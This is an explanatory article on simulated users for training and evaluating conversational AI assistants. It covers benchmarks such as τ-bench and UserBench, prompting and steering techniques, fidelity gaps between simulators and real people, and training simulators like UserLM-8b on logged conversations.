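# Simulated users for training and evaluating conversational assistants: how they are built, how they are used and how far they match real people

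## What a simulated user is and what it is used for

A user simulator, also called a simulated user, is a program that writes the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use it in place of a person, either to produce conversations for training an assistant or to measure how well an assistant performs. The assistant may be a chatbot that only writes text or a model that also calls tools, which are software functions that do things like look up an order or cancel a flight. Researchers built statistical simulators for spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s. The simulator is now usually a large language model, so the conversation is between two similar models.

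### The conversation loop

Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the simulator an intent, which is a short statement of what the user wants, and often a persona, which describes the user's background, values or manner. The assistant sees neither. The simulator writes an opening message, and the assistant answers, sometimes after calling tools. The simulator then reads the conversation so far and writes the next user turn.

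In many set-ups, the simulator ends the conversation by writing a fixed stop signal that the surrounding software detects, and a limit on the number of turns or actions ends the rest. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing systems that recommend things in conversation, includes a simulator that first uses a "stopping prompt" only to have the language model decide whether to continue, then uses another prompt to generate the next message. The full record of turns, tool calls and outcome is called a trajectory. A trajectory produced by letting the assistant and the simulator talk to each other is called a rollout.

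### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) presents a customer-service test that much later work builds on. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The assistant gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of invented customers. GPT-4 plays the customer and sees the conversation but not the assistant's tool calls.

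In one retail instruction, the simulator plays Yusuf Rossi from zip code 19122, who has received his order and wants to exchange two items. He wants a similar mechanical keyboard with clicky switches and a smart thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will accept one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything handled at once. The assistant cannot see this instruction or the expected answer, which is a single exchange call that lists both old items, both replacements and Rossi's credit card.

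The simulator opens with the order number and a mention of "a couple of exchanges". The assistant asks for an email address. The simulator's instruction doesn't include one, so it writes that it is not comfortable sharing one and offers the name and zip code instead, which is enough for a tool to find the account. The assistant then checks the keyboard stock, finds that the RGB version is unavailable and offers two full-size clicky models, one with a white backlight at $244.91 and one with no backlight at $269.16. The simulator picks the more expensive one, as instructed. After a confirmation, the assistant calls the exchange tool for only the keyboard.

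That is a mistake because the shop's policy allows only one exchange call per order and requires the assistant to collect every item first. When the simulator brings up the thermostat, the assistant finds a suitable model and gets another confirmation. But the order's status has already changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested", so the tool returns an error and the assistant transfers the case to a human agent.

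A short program scores each run. The reward is $r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. $r_{action}$ is 1 only if the final database matches the one the answer key produces. $r_{output}$ is 1 only if the assistant's messages contain all the figures the customer needed, such as a refund amount. In the Rossi run, the final database shows one exchanged item where the key has two, so the run scores 0.

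Yao and colleagues count the failure against the assistant. They point out that real customers don't know a shop's internal rules either, and the assistant has to cope with that. One could argue that the simulator was partly responsible, since it described its items one at a time although its goal was to have everything handled together.

The database check works only if every conversation that follows the instruction faithfully ends in the same database state, so the instruction gives a fallback for the backlight. To remove ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations, read the transcripts and rewrote the instructions. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times to find suspicious ones. An assistant that breaks the policy by skipping the customer's confirmation can still score 1. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic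 Tasks* that later audits also found faults in some tasks and rewards.

*T1-Bench* (2026) still uses the same loop between a simulated customer and a tool-calling assistant, with tasks that span several service domains. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a telecom domain in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the simulated user has tools of its own. This is closer to technical support, where the customer has to do some of the work on their own device.

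### Why developers replace people

Testing and training an assistant both require many conversations. Developers score the test conversations to compare assistants, and use the training conversations to update the assistant's weights. Some developers also have the simulated user give a rating at the end, as a customer might.

Cost and speed are two reasons to use simulated users instead of people. In the 2024 experiments, the simulator's side of a retail conversation cost about $0.23 and the assistant's side $0.38. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the older routine, in which experts wrote a few dialogue strategies by hand and tried each on real users. They needed many subjects to get statistically significant results, and each round of improvement was slow. *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark for simulators, adds that studies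 with people are hard to reproduce.

Repeatability allows a kind of measurement that would be awkward with people, who remember the last attempt. τ-bench can run the same customer with the same request eight times, varying only the random sampling of words. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimated chance that $k$ fresh trials would all succeed is

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

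which the benchmark then averages over tasks. An assistant that solves a task in six trials out of eight has a single-trial rate of 75 percent, but its estimated chance of solving it twice running is 15/28, about 54 percent. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, solved 61 percent of retail tasks on a single try and fewer than 25 percent on all of eight tries.

Safety is another reason to use simulated users, especially in training. An assistant learning by trial and error may cancel the wrong flight or give bad advice to someone in distress, but these mistakes do no harm when the flight and the person are simulated.

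Simulators are also useful for training because a fixed collection of dialogues contains only the moves that the old system happened to make. Schatzmann and colleagues pointed out that the best strategy may therefore be missing from the collection, however large it grows. The available collections were also far too small. They held about a thousand annotated dialogues, while one research group worked with a space of about $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states. A simulator can respond to moves that no one has tried before, but it may not respond as a person would. Zhou and colleagues found that language-model simulators are more cooperative than people.

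### The conversation as a decision process

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, where the standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

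In a conversation, the assistant's reply is the action and the user is part of the environment. Write $g$ for the intent, $h_t$ for the conversation so far and $a_t$ for the assistant's reply. The simulator then draws the next user turn from a probability distribution:

$$u_{t+1} \sim P_{sim}(u \mid g, h_t, a_t).$$

This is the transition function, the part of the model that determines what happens next. The assistant's policy depends on $h_t$ but not on the intent $g$, which the assistant never sees. The process is therefore partially observable, which is why it can be worth using a turn to ask a good question.

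τ-bench has two transition functions side by side. When the assistant calls a tool, ordinary Python code changes the database, and the same call on the same database always gives the same result. When the assistant writes to the customer, a language model samples the reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, put both under the heading of text world models: models that take a state and a candidate action and predict the resulting web page, terminal output or user reply.

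An invented shop's exchange tool is correct by definition, because the shop exists only as code, but a simulated customer can misrepresent the real customers it stands in for. Real customers' behavior follows some distribution $P_{human}$ that no one can write down. Training finds a policy that does well under the simulator's distribution, $P_{sim}$, and that policy may do worse under $P_{human}$ wherever the two differ. The difference between what happens with simulated users and with real ones is called the sim-to-real gap, a term borrowed from robotics.

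### How models learn from conversations

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes finished conversations and adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the words one side wrote. Fine-tuning on the assistant's turns produces a model that imitates the assistant, and fine-tuning on real users' turns produces a trained simulator. However, Schatzmann and colleagues observed that imitation can recover what a system did most often but not what it should have done.

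In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the better rollouts more likely. In the simplest version, the whole conversation receives one reward, like the 0 or 1 in τ-bench. With only that number, it is unclear which of up to 30 actions helped or hurt the result.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way of turning such rewards into weight changes. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes a score relative to its group:

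$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two rollouts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful rollouts and lowers it in the others. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

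The best-known form of preference optimisation, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one reply in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model so that the new model does not drift too far from it. DPO needs no new rollouts during training.

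When developers can't determine rewards or comparisons by checking a database, they often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a conversation and scores or labels it in place of a human rater. The simulated user, the assistant and the judge can therefore all be language models.

### Real conversations and what they leave out

Researchers learn how real people talk to assistants mostly from a few public collections of logged conversations. WildChat (2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in return for agreeing to have their chats recorded. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) is about the same size and covers 25 models, with conversations from a public demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. PRISM (2024) is much smaller, at about 8,000 conversations, but it includes information about the people talking. Its 1,500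 recruited participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and then rated replies from various models.

An ordinary log contains little besides the messages. If a person asks for a cover letter, receives one and writes nothing more, the log doesn't show whether they sent the letter or thought it useless and wrote their own, or whether they got the job. It also omits the reason for the request, so anyone who needs an intent for a simulator has to guess it from the messages. People who tried an assistant once and never returned contribute one short conversation each, while enthusiasts contribute hundreds. PRISM's surveys and ratings provide some of this missing information, but researchers recruited its participants for the purpose.

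A log also contains the user's response only to the reply the assistant actually gave. During training, a simulator has to respond to other replies the assistant could have given.

### From dialogue statistics to language models

In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed testing spoken dialogue systems against a statistical user. Their model worked with intentions, such as "provide destination city", rather than words. It was a table of probabilities $P(a_u \mid a_s)$ for each user action $a_u$ given the system's last action $a_s$. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young point out in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that each response fits the question before it but often makes no sense in the wider dialogue. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini refined the model to allow only the expected kinds of answer to each question, but the simulated user could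 still keep changing its goal or repeating itself. Later models added an explicit goal. When Schatzmann, Georgila and Young compared several of these simulators with real travel-booking dialogues, simple statistics were enough to tell the synthetic conversations from the real ones.

The agenda-based simulator of 2007 gave the simulated user a goal and a plan. In the example from Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues' *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, the goal is to find a central bar that serves beer and get its name, address and phone number. The plan, or agenda, is a stack of things still to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack, to be said next. The researchers set the probabilities by hand and trained a dialogue system on 60,000 simulated conversations, giving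 it 20 points for success and deducting one for every turn. Then 40 people tried the system, and 145 of their 160 dialogues ended with a correct venue. These simulators were easy to inspect, but someone had to specify every act in advance for each new domain. Neural networks that learned user behaviour from data reduced this work, but they needed plenty of data and were harder to interpret, as *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) recounts. Language models then removed the need for a fixed list of acts, and most researchers since have simply prompted an ordinary assistant model to play a user, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). The intent still gives the simulated user a goal, but a plain prompt has no equivalent of the stack, so the model has to work out from the conversation alone what its user has already said and what is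 still to come.

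## Prompting a language model to play the user

Prompting an ordinary assistant model to play the user requires no training data, and a developer can change the simulated user by editing a few sentences of the prompt. But some of the faults come from the model itself, and rewording the prompt has only a limited effect on them.

### The parts of a simulator prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for a customer of an outdoor shop:

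> You are a customer writing to an online shop's support assistant. Write only the customer's messages, and never mention that you are playing a role. You want a refund for the tent in order 4417, which arrived with a broken pole. If the shop will only replace it, accept a replacement that arrives before Friday. You work night shifts, you have never owned a tent before, and you type short messages in lower case. Mention each detail only when the assistant asks for it or when it becomes relevant. If the assistant asks for something not written here, say you don't have it. When the shop has agreed to a refund or a replacement, or when you would give up, write only END OF CHAT.

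The role statement at the top of the prompt works against the model's tendency to write like an assistant even when it is asking for help. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, gave a model the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture without instructing it to be a user. It asked for help with reviewing the manual, organising the parts and following each step "to ensure it is put together correctly and securely". Published prompts usually also tell the model not to step out of the role. The one in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tells it not to comment on the role or admit to being an AI.

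The prompt states the intent next, with a fallback like the one for Rossi's keyboard, so that the simulator doesn't have to make up an answer when the shop offers a replacement. Some intents also need material, such as an essay, code or data. The prompt in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) has the simulator invent this material and paste it in, so that it never asks for edits to a text it hasn't sent.

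The persona mostly changes how the customer writes. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task and the persona in separate blocks, so the persona can change while the task stays the same. The prompt had to mark the persona block as critical and spell out what it meant, for example that the model should omit punctuation if the person does. With milder wording, weaker models acknowledged the style instructions but still wrote polished prose.

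Without the rules on revealing information, the simulator could mention the order number, the broken pole and the Friday deadline in its first message, and the conversation would no longer test whether the assistant asks good questions. The rule about missing details keeps the simulator from inventing an email address that the shop's database doesn't contain.

If the prompt allows the stop signal only after success, a simulated customer whom the assistant has failed has to continue until the turn limit. That may suit a developer who wants to reach every branch of a task, but it leaves out users who would have given up and ended the conversation.

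### Preferences the assistant has to discover

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can find out what a user wants by giving a simulated user preferences about a trip that it doesn't state outright. The simulated user starts with a vague request that describes the basic trip and lists what it needs, such as a flight and a hotel. It has several preferences for each item, drawn from a set of 82. Each preference comes with prewritten remarks that imply it without naming it. For example, a user who wants direct flights talks about a tight schedule and keeping transit time short.

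GPT-4o plays the traveller and reveals preferences gradually, only through hints. It hints at a preference when the assistant asks about the relevant aspect of the trip. If the conversation goes a fixed number of turns without progress, the simulator hints at a randomly chosen preference without being asked.

The assistant searches a mock database and picks an option for each item. The best option scores 1, another option that satisfies every preference scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, when models were allowed one pick per item. The environment also records whether the user revealed each preference in answer to a question or unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained 26 percent of the preferences by asking and another 8 percent unprompted, while the small model Qwen3-8B obtained 11 percent by asking and 18 percent unprompted.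 The totals, 34 and 29 percent, are fairly close even though Qwen3-8B mostly waited for the user to volunteer preferences. The rule for stalled conversations is generous to assistants here, since a real traveller who isn't asked about a preference may end up with the wrong flight.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides how the user wants the assistant to behave during the task, whereas UserBench hides what the user wants to buy. It defines 14 preference attributes, such as how often the assistant should ask for confirmation and how it should handle errors, and groups them under transparency, pace, initiative and robustness. Each attribute has two or three settings, for 31 in all. Each simulated user gets one setting and an instruction never to state it outright. A user who likes a fast pace, for example, might put the whole task into one compact message.

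This requires tasks that leave the simulated user some choice in what to say. The researchers took multi-turn tasks from an existing tool-calling benchmark and had a language model rewrite the scripted user turns as a looser instruction, keeping the facts that determine the correct tool calls. They also turned behaviours such as asking for confirmation into tool calls, so a program can record them alongside bookings and file edits.

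Four assistant models then worked with these users, either with generic instructions or with an earlier conversation and an instruction to infer the user's preferences from it. On a five-point scale, LLM judges rated the fit with the user's preference at 3.28 with generic instructions and 3.88 with the earlier conversation. Because the conversation and the instruction to infer preferences were given together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Five volunteers rated a sample of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the judges' scores at 0.52 to 0.78. This supports the judges' ratings but is little evidence of how realistic the simulated users are, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these users may not cover the range of real people.

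Another problem with hiding a preference is that the simulator may never express it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. The benchmark pairs each of its 806 tasks with several users, each with a private persona card, and a neutral user without one. In five of the six domains, all versions of a task start with the same question and first reply, so the users diverge only after that. A separate audit checks whether the simulator kept to its card and the facts of the task.

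### Slipping back into the assistant's role

Prompted simulators tend to keep behaving like assistants, probably because developers train the underlying models to give complete, well-structured answers. *Flipping the Dialogue* describes real users as sometimes putting in partial effort and refining their request as they go. This difference is the argument for training a simulator on real users' turns instead of prompting an assistant model.

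Jeong and colleagues looked for this bias inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real conversations and had the model write two reflections on each, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. At the first word of each reflection they recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers a layer of the network computes as it processes text. Writing $h(d,\cdot)$ for the activations on conversation $d$, and $D$ for the set of conversations, the "user role vector" is the average difference:

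$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big).$$

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic largely cancels out and the difference in role remains. To steer the model, the researchers add this direction back while it reads and writes:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the push is 30 percent as long as the activation. Applying it at one of the network's earlier layers raised an LLM judge's score for user-like writing from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, more than a prompt asking for user-like messages did. Steering the opposite way lowered the score to 1.05. The model therefore seems to have an internal direction for sounding like a user.

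Acting like a particular user was harder. In 735 real conversations that all ended at the eighth turn, the researchers asked the model after each turn whether the user would quit. Steering raised the share of conversations in which the model predicted quitting at any point from 48 to 67 percent, but it picked the right turn at most 5.9 percent of the time. In SimulatorArena's maths tutoring task, where the simulator plays a struggling student, steering raised similarity to the real students from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and all of that gain came from writing style. A prompt that described the individual student and gave the length of the real messages reached 3.50 without steering.

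The researchers also counted how often the students' messages showed signs of difficulty:

| Share of student messages showing | Real students | Simulator, unsteered | Simulator, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it raised doubt and mistakes above their real rates, and the simulated students still asked about twice as many clarifying questions as the real ones. When the prompt described one student's writing style, strong steering lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20.

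The vector may be more useful for monitoring. In conversations without steering, activation along the user direction correlated with similarity to real conversations (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). The activation faded as conversations went on, which fits the common observation that personas drift. However, low activation doesn't prove that a simulator is bad. Detailed instructions about writing style slightly lowered activation, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the same kind of instructions made simulators more like the people they represented.

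### Knowing more than the user would

A persona can describe someone who lacks certain knowledge, but that knowledge is still in the model. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes simulators that sometimes have encyclopedic knowledge of a domain. This fault is hard to measure in open conversation, because nobody can say exactly what the simulated user should know.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on the same reading tests, using nearly 72,000 of the pupils' answers. The prompt described a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils averaged 69 percent, while the models averaged between 96 and 99 percent and their scores hardly varied. The newer and more capable models were further from the children. Random guessing averaged only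 38 percent, but its scores varied enough that their distribution was closer to the children's than any model's was.

Two simple fixes failed. An instruction to play a below-average pupil had little effect on one of the two models the researchers tested. Randomly flipping correct answers guaranteed the right average, but the errors were almost unrelated to which questions the children found hard.

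In their own remedy, the model first reads the passage and writes down at most four facts. The software then deletes the passage, and the model answers from those facts alone. Adults can hold roughly four items in working memory, according to the psychological research they draw on. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the simulator, the gap in average score shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Choosing the facts at random worked about as well as choosing the important ones, so the improvement seems to come from the limit itself.

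Simulated and real pupils still struggled with different questions. For the same model, the correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, while the correlation between two separate groups of real pupils was 0.90. A variant in which the model sees the question first and then notes two relevant facts reached 0.45, but its scores were still about 24 points too high. In both versions the notes are accurate paraphrases, whereas a child may remember a passage wrongly.

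The method also requires the answer to be in text that software can delete. A simulated patient's medical knowledge is in the model's weights, so a short list of remembered facts doesn't remove it.

### Exaggerating the persona

Zhu and colleagues use the term Directive Amplification for a model's overacting of a mood described in its prompt. τ-bench's instructions contain many such descriptions. Given the line "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5 mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the original instructions and 514 after the researchers removed the behavioural ones.

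The overacting changes test scores. GPT-4.1 was the assistant in every test. Removing the behavioural directives from the retail tasks raised its success rate with all six simulator models, from 61 to 68 percent on average. With GPT-4o simulating the customer, the rate rose from 60.5 to 77.2 percent. In the airline tasks, the average barely changed.

A prompt with no behavioural directions leads to the opposite fault. Every simulated user writes in tidy, complete sentences, which the researchers call the Formalism Ceiling. To avoid this, they took the directions from real people. They had GPT-4o write up to 15 commands for each of some 7,300 users, based on their WildChat histories, and pair the commands with quotations. One profile has a command to use "hmm" or "ahh" for hesitation, followed by two quotations in which that person did so. The quotations show the model how far to take each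 command, since commands alone can produce a caricature.

The researchers then re-created 600 real conversations and had an LLM judge compare each simulated user with the original on five dimensions. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Both figures include technical knowledge, which matched about 93 percent of the time with or without a profile. On the other four dimensions, the average rose from about 7 to 33 percent, a large gain, but most comparisons still failed. Writing style remained the hardest to match, at 26 percent. The simulator, the assistant and the judge were all GPT-4o, so the judge may have shared some of the simulator's blind spots.

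In τ-bench, these borrowed personas lowered the assistant's success by a little over three points on average compared with no persona. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to realistic friction, which probably explains some of it. In one task, a terse simulated customer asked the assistant to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the assistant cancelled four instead of two. In another, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. The simulator with a hesitant persona agreed to cancel at the first offer, and the benchmark counted this as the assistant's failure even though the simulator had not followed its instructions.

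### Losing the thread in long tasks

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) measured how well simulators follow long instructions. It used 500 travel-booking tasks of 11 to 38 steps each, with instructions of about 930 words. A simulator might have to ask for a hotel on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, and later book a taxi for one hour after whichever train was available. A script fixed which requests succeeded, and the assistant made almost no errors, so the simulator caused nearly every departure from the expected sequence.

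A simulator passes a task only if it makes every request in the right order with the right details. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3 32B passed 25 percent of the tasks and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1 passed 85 percent. When a simulator failed, it had typically skipped an option, such as by jumping from Monday to Friday, or ended the conversation early.

The assistant's wording mattered as much as the choice between the larger models. As the simulator, Qwen3 235B completed 63 percent of the tasks when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 93 percent when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. The repeated details served as the simulator's memory. An evaluation comparing these two assistants would wrongly rate the wordier one as more skilled.

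The remedy, ReUST (short for "reasoning and user state tracking"), has the simulator write a private note before each message. The note records the current task, what happened last, which options it has tried, which remain and what to do next. It restores something like the agenda of the 2007 simulators, except that the language model has to keep it up to date itself. The researchers compared it with simpler aids on Qwen3 235B, using an assistant that reported only success or failure:

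| What the simulator gets or writes each turn | Tasks completed as instructed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 72.6% |
| Full goal repeated | 64.2% |
| Free-text summary, current task and next action | 80.0% |
| List of tried and remaining options, without outcomes | 35.0% |
| ReUST note | 93.2% |

The bare list did so badly because it didn't record whether the last attempt had worked. In half the runs, the simulator booked its taxi and then kept asking for the other car models. ReUST also made the assistant's wording matter much less, and it brought DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate to 97 percent. But on the 32-billion-parameter model it lowered the pass rate from 25 to 17 percent, and longer tasks still went wrong more often than short ones.

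These scores measure how well the simulator follows its instructions, which Teja and colleagues distinguish from human-likeness. Real customers backtrack and change their minds, and few could remember 930 words of conditions. An obedient simulator is useful for testing whether an assistant handles every branch of a booking, but it would not represent an ordinary traveller well.

Another way to control the simulator is to tell it at each turn what kind of move to make, such as amending a request or supplying a detail. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), this made prompted simulators 6 to 26 percentage points more likely to make the right kind of move, although simulators trained to follow such instructions did even better.

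### Deliberately difficult users

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulators for four kinds of difficult customer: those who ask for services the assistant can't provide, wander off the subject, lose their temper, or send clipped or half-finished messages. It is hard to make a customer difficult without making the task impossible, as some of the borrowed personas in τ-bench did.

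The researchers handle much of the simulated user's behaviour outside the main prompt. One module splits the goal into pieces and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. Another checks that the conversation isn't ending too soon. To produce a half-finished message, the software cuts the text at a random point and marks the lost details as unsent, so that the simulator supplies them later. Two events can trigger anger: the assistant reports a failure, or the user has provided everything and still has no result. The chance of an outburst rises with each trigger, and after the first one the user stays cynical. The researchers reran any conversation in which the user had not conveyed the full goal.

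Users who wandered off the subject lowered success the most, by 29 percent on average relative to cooperative users. On a set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell only from 93 to 89 percent, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano's fell from 24 to 10 percent. Assistants apologized repeatedly to angry users, which used up steps. A conversation counts as failed after 30 steps, so part of the drop in success depends on that limit.

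A simulator whose prompt only described the same behaviours was usually easier for the assistant than the modular one. When users both wandered and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1 mini completed 88 percent of the booking tasks with the prompt-only simulator and 76 percent with the modular one. The modular simulator was harder in five of the six combinations tested on those tasks. Nine annotators judged it more realistic in about 70 percent of comparisons, but they were choosing between two simulators, and the study doesn't establish how often real customers behave in these ways.

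The same simulators can supply training data. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on successful conversations with cooperative users only. The model then completed 92 percent of tasks with cooperative users but 61 percent with users who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult users to the training data raised the second figure to 86 percent without lowering the first. The same simulator produced the training conversations and played the test users, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how that simulator plays difficult users.

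## Training a user simulator on logged conversations

The alternative to prompting is to fine-tune a model on messages that real people sent to assistants. The model then learns typos, half-stated requests and abrupt endings from examples, so nobody has to describe them in a prompt. The main example is UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter simulator that Naous and colleagues released with *Flipping the Dialogue*. Other researchers have since used the same method.

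### From logs to training examples

The researchers started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat. Many were near-copies because people had pasted in the same prompt template with small changes. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. To keep the simulator from spending much of its training imitating a few templates, the researchers counted seven-word sequences that recurred across opening messages, checked the most frequent ones by hand and removed the near-duplicates. This left 384,336 conversations. The problem is worse in a later release of WildChat, where a similar filter removed about three-quarters of the English conversations (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*).

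The next step is to split the conversations by user into training, validation and test sets, using hashed IP addresses to tell users apart. If the same person appeared in both the training and test sets, the model could score well just by learning that person's habits.

GPT-4o writes the missing intents by reading each whole conversation and summarising the user's goal in a sentence, without the specifics. In one example from its prompt, a user asks whether a drug called Allertine causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and then how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. The intent for this conversation is to get information about strategies for losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on weight.

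A conversation with $K$ user turns then becomes $K+1$ training examples. The Allertine conversation has three user turns, so it gives four:

| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| The intent | The Allertine question |
| The intent, the Allertine question and its answer | The antihistamine question |
| The intent and the first two questions with their answers | The sugar question |
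| The intent and all three questions with their answers | The end-of-conversation marker |

The marker is a new token (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). People rarely announce that they are leaving, so the log shows only that no further message came. The last example from each conversation trains the model to predict the marker at that point. The 343,951 training conversations gave 1,047,930 examples, so the average conversation had about two user turns, and about a third of the examples teach the model to stop.

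The intent has to be vague for this to work. If it contains everything the user said, the model learns to copy it out, according to preliminary analyses by Naous and colleagues. But developers need some intent to direct the simulator towards a task. Naous and colleagues also found that models trained without intents predicted users better when given one at test time, though models trained with intents benefited more.

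### The training loss and perplexity

Let $g$ be the intent, $c_t$ everything said before the user's turn $t$, and $u_{t,k}$ the $k$-th token of that turn. Turn $K+1$ is the end marker. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1}\sum_{k}\log P_\theta\big(u_{t,k}\mid g,\, c_t,\, u_{t,<k}\big).$$

The model receives the assistant's words as part of $c_t$, but they don't count towards the loss. Fine-tuning an assistant uses the same formula with the roles reversed.

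To measure the result, the researchers used perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ of real users' messages,

$$\text{PPL} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{N} P_\theta(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\Big)^{-1/N}.$$

This equals the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The researchers tested on WildChat conversations from users outside the training set and on PRISM, which played no part in the training:

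| Model | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, no intent | PRISM, with intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 48.13 | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.40 | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 18.58 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 14.92 | 7.42 |

When given the user's intent on PRISM, UserLM-8b scored 7.42 (lower is better), while the instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 36.29. The best model not trained to simulate users was a smaller instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 20.80.

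The measured improvement depends heavily on the set-up. Suh and colleagues repeated the training method with their own filtering and a different model to write the intents. Their trained version of Llama 3 8B reached a perplexity of 4.06 on held-out WildChat conversations, close to UserLM-8b's 4.33. Before training, the same base model scored 7.71 in their set-up and 48.13 in that of Naous and colleagues. Training therefore roughly halved perplexity in the first set-up and cut it by a factor of eleven in the second. Perplexity also scores each message after a real conversation history, so it can't be used to tell whether a simulator goes wrong after several turns of its own.

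### Starting from a base model

A base model has been trained only to continue text, not yet to be an assistant. It simulates users poorly without further training, as the table shows, but Naous and colleagues found it a better starting point than an instruction-tuned model. When they trained the instruction-tuned 8B model on the same conversations, its perplexity on PRISM was 27.25, well above that of UserLM-8b, which was trained from the base model, with or without an intent. The instruction-tuned version also copied more words from the intent, and its text scored as less human on an AI-text detector. It was slightly better at keeping to its role and its intent.

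Base models tend to sound more like real users than instruction-tuned models do, probably because people wrote most of the text a base model learns from, while instruction tuning pushes the model towards a single assistant's voice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models without further training. In a travel-planning task, the instruction-tuned versions stated 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, while base models and real people stated about one. When asked how they were doing, a real participant said they were fine and thanked the other speaker, while the instruction-tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

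But base models can produce messages that go off topic or no longer fit what the person wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model pick one without rewriting it. This kept most of the variety in the base model's messages.

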